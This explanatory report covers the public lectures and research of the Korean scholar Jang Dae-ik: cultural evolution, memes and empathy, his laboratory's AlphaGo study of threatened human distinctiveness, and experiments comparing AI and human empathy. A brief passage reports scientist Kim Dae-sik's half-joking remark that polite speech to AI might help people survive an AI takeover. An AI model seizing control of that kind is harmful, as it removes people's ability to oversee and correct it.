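# Jang Dae-ik's television and YouTube lectures on AI and the future of humanity

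## Who Jang Dae-ik is and the ideas behind the lectures

Jang Dae-ik (장대익, also written Dayk Jang) is a South Korean scholar of evolution and philosopher of science who lectures to the general public, on television and YouTube, about evolution, artificial intelligence and what it means to be human. Jang's academic work is about why people cooperate on such a large scale and how culture changes. Jang began including AI in that work after 2016, when a computer program beat a Korean champion at the board game Go.

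Jang earned a degree in mechanical engineering in 1994 from KAIST, a leading South Korean science and technology university. After research stays in London and at Kyoto University's primate institute, Jang completed a doctorate in the history and philosophy of science at Seoul National University in 2005. In 2006 and 2007 Jang worked at the Center for Cognitive Studies at Tufts University in Massachusetts, then led by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a prominent defender of the theory of memes. Jang joined the Seoul National University faculty in 2010, and in 2019 became a full professor and served as president of the Korean Society for Cognitive Science.

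On a profile page at Seoul National University, Jang still gives the Seoul professorship as current. That is probably out of date. Librairie Coréenne's *Darwinian intelligence* page carries a publisher's text, written for the edition that appeared ten years after the 2012 original, in which Jang is a distinguished professor at Gachon University's College of Entrepreneurship. (Librairie Coréenne is a bookseller that reproduces Korean publishers' descriptions in translation.)

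Jang also has a professional interest in AI. From June 2020 he directed a Seoul National University centre for research on AI in education, and that November he became chief executive of Transverse, a faculty start-up. The profile lists no product, so it is unclear how much the company depends on AI.

Jang had long written for the public before giving these lectures. *Darwin's Table*, first published in 2008, presents the disputes of modern evolutionary theory as a fictional debate among its leading figures, according to Librairie Coréenne's page on the book. Jang also made the first Korean translation of the first edition of *On the Origin of Species*. When creationists petitioned to change how Korean school textbooks cover evolution, Jang persuaded other academics to write a rebuttal and gave interviews to *Nature* and *Science*, according to the research statement of Jang's Lab for Human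 Nature Studies & Philosophy of Biology.

### Cooperation and copying

Jang's book *Ultrasocial* is about ultrasociality, the unusually strong human capacity to cooperate, learn from others and live in large groups. According to Becoming Human, an educational website on human origins, cooperation among millions of unrelated people is an evolutionary puzzle because most large-scale cooperation in nature is among relatives. The workers in an ant colony, for example, are usually siblings.

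According to William Hamilton's rule for help among relatives, a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and recipient, *b* is the benefit to the recipient, and *c* is the cost to the helper. For full siblings *r* is one half, and for first cousins it is one eighth. For strangers it is close to zero, so the inequality fails unless *c* is also close to zero.

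Suppose a villager knows how to make a good hoe. Teaching a sister to make one takes an afternoon, which Hamilton's rule may justify. Teaching an unrelated neighbour has to benefit the villager in some other way. One possibility is that the neighbour returns the favour. The lesson is then worthwhile if the benefit of that favour, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, exceeds the value of the afternoon. The primatologist Michael Tomasello has proposed another possibility, the interdependence hypothesis. If two people can bring in food only by working together, each has a stake in the other's health, since a starving partner can't help tomorrow. Jang admires this work, and said in an endorsement on the Korean edition's page at Librairie Coréenne that nobody had looked as deeply into the gap between humans and other apes.

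Child-rearing may have had a similar effect. Jang draws on the evolutionary biologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, who argues that human mothers long relied on help from grandmothers, older siblings, aunts and even visitors from neighbouring communities. Hrdy thinks this shared care explains how humans, who were rare 100,000 years ago, spread across the globe.

All these routes are limited because they work best where people know each other. In *Darwin's Garden*, another of his books, Jang cites as evidence Robin Dunbar's estimate, based on the size of the human neocortex, that natural human groups number about 150. The estimate extrapolates from other primates and has a wide margin of error, but even a generous reading leaves it thousands of times smaller than the population of a modern city. To explain how people cooperate in such large groups, most theorists point to culture, such as shared rules,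 reputations spread by gossip, and punishment for cheats. Some also hold that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals and genes, a theory that Jang has examined critically in academic work.

Culture depends on people learning from others, which itself needs explaining. A villager who works out how to make a hoe alone takes weeks and ruins good wood, while a copier has a working hoe in a day. Selection should therefore favour a readiness to copy, but only up to a point. As copiers become more common, fewer people test their tools in the soil, and more copiers pick up designs that no longer suit it. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that, in a simple model of this kind, copying spreads until copiers do exactly as well as people who learn alone, leaving the population as a whole no better off than it was without copying. Copying makes everyone better off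 only if people copy selectively (taking the design of the neighbour with the best harvest, for example) or copy first and then tinker.

Knowledge accumulates when people copy what others have made and tinker with it. This process is central to cultural evolution, the change over time in ideas, skills and artefacts as people copy, alter and select them. The hoe, for example, might start as a pointed stick. Somebody widens the point. A few generations later somebody lashes a stone blade across the end of the handle, and much later a smith replaces the stone with iron. Each person only has to change the version they copied, and none of them could have designed the iron hoe from nothing.

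How far the process goes depends on how faithfully people copy. As a toy calculation, suppose each generation preserves each useful feature of the hoe with probability *p* and adds one new feature. If the hoe has *n* features now, the next generation's hoe will have *pn* + 1 on average, and the average eventually settles at 1/(1 − *p*). That is two features when *p* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99. A modest improvement in imitation can therefore give one species much more complex tools than another.

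Jang emphasises imitation for much the same reason. According to the publisher's text on Librairie Coréenne's *Darwin's Garden* page, he attributes civilisation to a sophisticated ability to imitate, which evolved over a long period and let people pass on knowledge and skills without relying on genes. Culture can also affect biology. Once a village depends on its tools, quick learners eat better and raise more children, so culture influences how human minds evolve. This feedback is central to the biologist Kevin Laland's theory of human origins, as Librairie Coréenne's *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony* page describes.

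### What memes add

One could accept all of this without believing in memes. Richard Dawkins coined the word in 1976 for a unit of culture, such as an idea or a tune, that spreads when people copy it. In meme theory, memes are replicators, like genes. A replicator gives rise to copies of itself with variations, and some variants leave more copies than others. Natural selection follows, whatever the replicator is made of.

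Jang has supported and developed this theory, from its possible basis in the brain to its use in explaining industrial innovation. In *Darwin's Garden* he proposes a "general replicator theory" that covers animals, humans and artefacts. Dawkins had described bodies as survival machines for genes. Jang argues that humans are also survival machines for memes, and that a full explanation of human behaviour must account for the fitness of both genes and memes.

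The practical difference is in who benefits. Suppose a fashion for heavy carved handles reaches the village. The carving takes days and makes the hoe tiring to use, but visitors notice it and copy it when they go home. The fashion spreads even though it harms the harvest, because its spread depends on people noticing and copying it. A theory based only on benefits to the farmers or their genes would have trouble explaining this. Jang also devotes a chapter of the book to whether any boundary separates humans from non-humans. There he draws on "intentional systems", Dennett's term for anything whose behaviour people can predict by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, which includes chess programs as well as chess players.

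The main objection to memes comes from the anthropologist Dan Sperber, who argues that minds mostly rebuild ideas rather than copy them. Sperber says a copy must be caused by the original, resemble it, and get from it the information that makes the two alike. An apprentice watching a hoe-maker sees some strokes of an adze and a finished tool, but not the plan in the maker's head, and has to work out the rest. Two apprentices may end up with similar hoes because both have human hands, the same local wood and the same weeds to kill. In that case, most of the resemblance comes from the learners and their surroundings, so a self-copying "hoe meme" explains little.

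Dawkins replies that learners who grasp the purpose of an action can correct accidental errors in it. If the master's hand slips and leaves a notch in the blade, the apprentice leaves the notch out and passes on a clean design. This kind of reconstruction protects the design from decay. The reply works well for skills with definite steps, such as knots or recipes. It is weaker for a political outlook or a religious belief, where there is no agreed standard for what counts as an error.

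Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd, who build mathematical models of culture, have responded differently, arguing that a population can accumulate improvements even when each individual copies badly, so long as learners draw on several people or favour successful ones. Their argument defends cultural evolution but gives little support to the idea of memes, since it doesn't require any faithfully copied unit. The account of the improving hoe is therefore better supported than Jang's claim that humans are machines for spreading memes. Jang acknowledges the controversy and, in the research statement, describes a study under way to examine it.

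### Whose side empathy takes

People who can cooperate with strangers do not always want to, and Jang's later work is about the limits of goodwill. It relies on a distinction between emotional empathy, feeling what another person feels, and cognitive empathy, working out what another person thinks or feels by taking their point of view. The psychologist Jamil Zaki, who runs Stanford's Social Neuroscience Laboratory, told Stanford News (2019) that the two activate almost entirely different parts of the brain.

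When a neighbour's hoe breaks at planting time, a villager may wince and lend a spare. This quick response is emotional empathy, and it may not extend to a family in the rival village across the river. To see what a broken hoe means for that family, the villager has to reason that the family will plant late and go hungry in spring, and may come raiding.

In *The Radius of Empathy* (공감의 반경, 2022), Jang argues that South Korea's political divisions come from too much emotional empathy. People feel intensely for their own side and, partly for that reason, come to hate the other. He proposes widening the radius within which people take others' points of view. Librairie Coréenne's *Radius of empathy* page, which covers the revised edition of June 2025, presents the president's declaration of martial law on 3 December 2024 as an extreme case of the same problem. Jang's research on extending empathy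 to outsiders goes back to work on the 2018 inter-Korean summits.

Other researchers at least partly share the diagnosis. In *The Empathy and Justice Contemplated From the Neuroscientific Perspective*, the psychiatrist Ji-Woong Kim (2022) describes empathy as biased towards the ingroup, so that people may, without realising it, feel sympathy or malicious pleasure at someone's suffering depending on that person's group. This supports the claim that emotional empathy is partial. The claim that an excess of it caused the events of December 2024 is much larger, and ambition or fear of prosecution could explain much of what politicians do.

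Jang cites Northern Ireland as evidence that the radius of empathy can widen. Thirty years of conflict there killed about 3,600 people before the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. By Jang's account, young Catholics and Protestants then studied and volunteered together and gradually stopped seeing each other as enemies. The example is encouraging but weak evidence, since most pupils there still attend separate schools and the peace had many other causes. Jang says contact helps when the groups share a goal and feel safe enough to admit mistakes. But cognitive empathy doesn't make people kind, since swindlers need it too. Taking the other side's point of view will reduce hostility only in people who already have some wish to get along.

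### The match in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and won 4 to 1. South Korea has professional Go tournaments, and Lee was a national celebrity. Korean broadcasters showed the games live. Within days the government had announced a large fund for AI research, and AI had become a common topic of conversation. Jang's laboratory later ran experiments on how people react to defeats like Lee's.

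*Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, a *Scientific American* blog essay from the week of the match, used the hoe to reassure readers. A hoe digs up roots better than a handaxe but cuts wood worse, and the essay argued that machines likewise win at well-defined tasks by giving up every other ability. People would stay valuable because human intelligence keeps building on itself and changing the rules of the game. This claim about human intelligence is close to the theory of cultural evolution. The claim about machines has held up poorly, since general-purpose AI models now write software, prove theorems and draft essays without a separate design for each task.

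## What the recorded lectures say about AI, and to whom

None of Jang's lectures on AI has a confirmed recording, transcript or broadcaster's listing, so there is no sound basis for stating their titles, dates or specific arguments. It is also unclear whether his message changed after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The closest substitute is his written research statement, which covers some of the same subjects but is meant for readers interested in his academic work.

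### What Jang has written about AI

In the statement, Jang describes the match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo as a psychological threat that people actually experienced. Members of his laboratory spent two and a half years on experiments about that threat and how people cope with it, and he considers this the most significant of his research on human sociality. He is interested in how a machine's victory affects the people watching, which is a separate question from what machines will be able to do next or whether people can control them.

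Jang also uses the question of what is unique about humans as his main example of a problem that no single science can solve. He argues that a persuasive answer needs both experimental findings and philosophical work to fit them together. AlphaGo illustrates this, although Jang doesn't apply the argument to it himself. The match showed that machines can also play Go at the highest level, but whether playing Go well was ever an important part of being human depends on what "important" means. A lecturer who tells an audience that humans still have something machines lack therefore has to defend both the claim that machines lack it and the claim that it matters.

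The risk Jang discusses in the statement is thus psychological. He does not mention job losses, dependence on AI, misaligned goals (an AI pursuing aims its makers did not intend), human extinction or AI regulation. His examples of the social, ethical and legal problems of technology are brain science and genome editing. These omissions are weak evidence about the lectures, because a summary of research leaves out subjects on which a scholar has opinions but no studies, and a television audience may well ask about jobs. The statement is also undated, and Jang most likely wrote it several years before ChatGPT, since he describes work on the 2018 inter-Korean summits as recent.

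There is even less evidence about the opportunities. Jang directs a centre for AI in education, which suggests that he expects AI to be useful in teaching but does not show what he thinks it should do in a classroom or what he advises parents and students.

### Two other scientists who speak to the public

The KAIST brain scientist Kim Dae-sik talks about AI more dramatically. On 14 May 2026 Kim predicted on the KBS2 programme *Problem Child in House* that AI may have autonomy in three to five years, according to An (2026), in *You Should Use Honorifics with ChatGPT*. Kim had earlier recommended on YouTube that people address AI in the polite forms that Korean speakers use to show respect. On the programme Kim called this advice half joking and half serious, since it might improve a person's chances of surviving if AI ever took over the world. Kim also expected people to use their brains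 less, and imagined them paying to learn Excel as mental exercise in 30 years' time. Kim said that talking to AI has already changed how people talk to each other, with more young people addressing friends as if they were writing prompts. Kim cited a recent paper for this, but An does not identify it, which makes the claim hard to check. The forecast about autonomy is also hard to assess, because Kim did not define the word. AI agents already plan and carry out tasks by themselves, so the forecast adds something only if Kim meant more than that, such as an AI that chooses its own goals. The biologist Choe Jae-chun, a distinguished professor at Ewha Womans University, has taken part in a newspaper series on what generative AI means for artists, which Kim hosts with the choreographer Kim Hye-yeon. Choe's instalment is Asia Economy's *Evolutionary Biologist Choi Jaecheon Talks About AI and Humans*.

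### Who pays for lectures on AI

It is unclear how many people have watched Jang on television or YouTube, but there is better information about the market for paid talks. In its annual trend report, *2026년 인플루엔셜 특강 트렌드 리포트* (2026), the South Korean lecture agency Influential analysed the 1,901 requests it received in 2025. Technology and science made up 21.1% of requests, or about 400, more than any other subject. Choe was the second most requested professor and Kim the eighth. Jang is not on any of the agency's lists, but they cover only its own clients and the most popular names, so he may still give many paid talks.

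These audiences are much smaller than a broadcaster's. According to Influential, 56% of the talks were for 100 people or fewer, 80% took place in person, and the most common length was an hour and a half. About a third were for staff of all ranks, nearly another third were for team leaders and executives, and about a quarter were for the clients' own customers.

Influential reports strong demand from companies for practical talks on how to use AI at work, with examples that employees could apply immediately. A talk on evolution and human nature would not meet that demand, and would fit better under the humanities, which rose five places to become the third most popular subject. The agency interprets the rise as a search for what is essentially human as technology advances. Its figures suggest a narrower explanation, since the humanities were the most requested subject for customer events,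 whose organizers may simply want an enjoyable talk. The humanities accounted for 23.7% of requests for those events and 22% of requests from public institutions, but only 3.6% of requests from large companies.

Influential predicted more demand in 2026 for talks on human insight that technology cannot reproduce. It offered no evidence that such insight exists, and it has a commercial interest in the idea. The same forecast covers AI risks that company managers would have to deal with, but not extinction or loss of control. The risks it covers are leaked data, security failures, biased algorithms, and employees who feel overwhelmed by the pace of change or isolated from colleagues.

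## What experiments show about people's response to capable machines

Jang's laboratory published its AlphaGo experiments in February 2020. The experiments are based on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s and 1980s. According to the theory, people draw part of their self-worth from the groups they belong to, and they defend their group's standing when a comparison with another group threatens it.

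A football supporter whose team has just lost badly could switch teams or look forward to the rematch, but may prefer to point out that the winners have money and no loyal fans. Social identity theorists call this social creativity, which means restoring a group's standing by giving more weight to qualities on which it still compares well. People who lose to a machine have few other options, because they can't leave the human species and no amount of practice is likely to put Go players back ahead of the programs.

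### The study by Jang's laboratory

A defeat by a machine threatens human distinctiveness, the belief that humans have qualities that set them apart. In a preliminary study for *Compensating for the loss of human distinctiveness* (2020), Cha, Baek and five colleagues, including Jang as last author, found that the Go champion's defeat threatened people's sense of humans as rational and refined. They predicted that people would compensate by valuing other human qualities more.

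In Studies 1 to 3, the researchers prompted some participants to think about how humans compare with machines, then compared their answers with those of a control group. The prompted participants tended to rate qualities such as emotional responsiveness as uniquely human in Study 1, and to rate humans as superior to machines on such qualities in Studies 2 and 3. In Study 4, the perception that the threatened qualities were no longer distinctively human led people to rate the alternative ones as valuable to being human. The paper's abstract gives the direction of these results but not the number of participants, the rating scales or the effect sizes, so the shifts may have been large or small.

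Suppose an accountant who has always thought careful reasoning makes humans special reads that a program has beaten a Go champion. A machine now does some of that reasoning better than people do. That afternoon, a researcher asks the accountant to rate how uniquely human various qualities are. The accountant gives emotional responsiveness a six out of seven, but would have given it a five the day before. The accountant is now surer that machines can't feel, despite having learned nothing new about whether they can.

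The results of Studies 1 to 3 could also be explained without injured pride, since anyone asked to think about machines alongside people may notice feelings as the obvious difference. Study 4 is the best evidence against this explanation because it links the change to a sense of loss. How strong that evidence is depends on whether the researchers induced the sense of loss or only measured it, which is unclear from the abstract. If they only measured it, a general unease about technology could explain both the sense of loss and the higher ratings.

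### Does the effect hold up?

AlphaGo prompted similar work in California. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes how the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people discussing the program's victories kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do. The psychologists listed 20 human attributes, including ten they thought AI shared, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten they thought distinctive to humans. In a survey of 200 people, respondents broadly agreed with the division.

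About 800 other people then read an article on either the AI revolution or the remarkable features of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes higher. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect, and it appeared again when they only told participants that AI was improving. The distinctive attributes included "having culture" and "having relationships". An audience that has just heard about AI may therefore be unusually ready to accept culture and cooperation, Jang's subjects, as the core of being human.

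Readers of the AI article did not downgrade logic or the other shared attributes, but *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, a 2025 study of Chinese participants, found the opposite. In the first of its three experiments, which had 240 participants, some people read that systems such as ChatGPT were highly capable of planning, communicating and thinking, while others read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner were still primitive. On a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans), the first group rated such abilities at 4.65 on average and the second at 5.20. A second experiment, with 350 people, found a similar drop for these abilities but no change in ratings for the capacity to feel.

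The wording of that scale weakens the result, because someone who has just learned that ChatGPT plans well might call planning more essential for robots than before without thinking it any less important for humans. The researchers suggest another reason their result differed from Jang's study and the Stanford work: both of their groups had robots in mind, so both may already have been rating feelings highly. In the third experiment, with 330 people, they directly varied how blurred the line between robots and humans seemed. Blurring the line lowered ratings for thinking and planning but explained little more than 1% of the variation.

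Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *Moving the Goal Posts* reports that after ChatGPT's release, people discussing art on Reddit and critics writing for Artnet gave more weight to criteria that don't apply to AI. Many other things changed in those months and could explain the shift, but an experiment with an AI-made sculpture produced a similar result.

People can fall back on creativity as well as on social qualities. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance* describes a pilot study of 194 people, most of whom thought automation was more likely to replace basic technical skills than creative ones. That belief was already open to doubt, since AI had been composing music and drawing illustrations for some time.

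Social creativity also requires a quality in which machines still seem inferior to people. *AI-induced dehumanization* describes what can happen when people see no such quality. When machines seemed socially and emotionally skilled, people credited them with something like a human mind, then judged human employees to be less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that no human has, which restored a contrast between machines and people.

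### A real difference or a consolation

These studies all measure what people come to believe or value, and none tests whether machines lack the qualities in question. The experiments therefore allow two readings of a lecturer who tells an audience that machines may reason better than people but that empathy and cooperation remain human.

Jang may be describing a real difference between people and chatbots. People get hungry, fall ill and depend on each other for help, and their emotions are tied to those needs, which a chatbot doesn't have. His emphasis on culture and cooperation can't have started as a reaction to AlphaGo, since he was working at Dennett's centre, which is associated with meme theory, ten years before the match.

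Alternatively, the lecture may itself be an example of social creativity. Monin points out that when people compared themselves with animals, they named language, reason and logic as the defining human traits. Using language and using logic are now both on the list of attributes humans share with AI. A speaker who turns to empathy just as machines master reasoning is doing what the participants in Jang's study did, and the audience has a motive to welcome the change.

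Both readings of the lecture can be true, because a comforting belief may also be correct. Knowing the motive is a reason to check the claim about sociality against what machines do, and the results are mixed. Theories of ultrasociality mostly explain how humans differ from other apes. A trait that separates people from chimpanzees need not separate them from a language model, which acquired its abilities largely by learning from human writing. The model does rather well if the test is learning from others, but worse if the test is Tomasello's idea of interdependence, because it doesn't rely on partners for food. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that humans need each other than the claim that only humans learn from each other.

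### How people rate empathy from a machine

Empathy is easier to test, at least in writing. The University of Toronto's *ChatGPT perceived to be more empathetic than human crisis responders* describes four experiments by Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues, published in 2025. Participants judged written replies to people in good and bad situations. The replies came from ChatGPT, ordinary people and trained crisis responders, and participants rated ChatGPT's as the most compassionate.

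Accounts differ on what happened when participants knew who had written each reply. The university's article says their preference shifted once they learned that AI was the author. Live Science's *People find AI more compassionate than mental health experts, study finds* reports that they still preferred the AI replies. A later paper co-written by Michael Inzlicht, one of Ovsyannikova's co-authors, reports the same, which makes that version more likely.

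The experiment shows that onlookers find ChatGPT's wording compassionate. It provides little evidence of how the replies would affect someone in distress, and no evidence of what the writer felt, since a crisis responder may feel a great deal and still type two flat sentences.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* reports a simple explanation for the machine's success from the psychologist Mark Thornton. When hundreds of people guess the weight of a cow, the average usually beats most of the individual guesses because the errors cancel out. A model trained on countless human attempts at comfort may average out the clumsy ones in much the same way. If Thornton is right, the compassion in the reply comes from the many people whose attempts the model learned from.

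*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had written theirs. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than the others did, and felt better after reading them.

Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated one of the nine studies. Participants described a recent emotional experience, waited 60 seconds and read a reply labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The human label raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations in the original study, a modest effect, and by 0.47 in Zhao's replication, which had 272 participants and used a different AI model.

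In Zhao's data, the label clearly affected how much participants felt the responder shared their feelings and cared. Its effect on how well they felt the responder understood their situation was smaller and not statistically significant. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that replies emphasising shared feeling and care accounted for most of the label's effect.

In *The Radius of Empathy*, Jang argues for more cognitive empathy, the kind people seem to mind least from a machine. They most want a human for emotional empathy, which Jang blames for South Korea's political hatreds. This makes it awkward to combine Jang's argument with the claim that empathy sets humans apart, and a lecturer who makes that claim should say which kind of empathy they mean.

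The label experiments also cannot show why people rate the machine lower. People may believe, correctly, that it feels nothing, and they may also be protecting human distinctiveness. *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026) reports ten studies in which people who saw humans and AI as rivals felt a greater threat to human identity and responded partly by denying AI's competence. The same defensiveness could explain some of the lower ratings of machine empathy.

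### Choosing a person anyway

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between replies from a human and an AI. In three studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as a father's sudden death, and each time picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "human" and "AI". In a fourth study, participants described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them. Participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time, depending on the study, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. But they rated the AI replies as more empathic and said these made them feel more heard.

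The machine's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. In the first study, where undergraduate assistants wrote them, it was 0.89 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers used replies picked for their quality, some written by crisis responders, the lead on empathy fell to 0.18 points. For participants' own experiences, it was 0.26 points. Every human reply in these studies was a single message from a stranger. The studies did not compare the machine with a sister or an old friend, to whom a bereaved person would more often turn.

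One answer to the high ratings is that being cared for by a person matters apart from the wording. The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, explains that a person's empathy helps predict how they will act later. If a neighbour walks over to commiserate about a broken hoe, the villager learns that the neighbour will probably lend a spare at planting time. A well-written note from a chatbot carries no such information. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments in which the effort people thought a human had made strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support they perceived.

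Some of the other evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. Participants in all four choice studies thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. The "human" in the label experiment that Zhao repeated was an anonymous participant who was never going to give anyone practical help. People may be carrying over a habit from ordinary life, where sympathy usually comes from someone they will meet again.

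*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, emphasizes how the recipient feels. The paper also argues that AI can express empathy without some human biases, which is directly relevant to Jang's worry about people who feel only for their own side. A chatbot could write equally warmly to people on both sides, but that would not make either side care about the other, which is the change Jang hopes for.

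The two positions conflict less than they seem, because comfort tonight is different from help next month. A machine can already provide some comfort, but for later help people still have reason to prefer someone who knows them and will be around, whatever machines turn out to feel. Wenger and colleagues ask whether the preference for humans would weaken with an AI that a person had talked to for a long time, such as the companion app Replika. Their experiments can't answer that because they used single replies.
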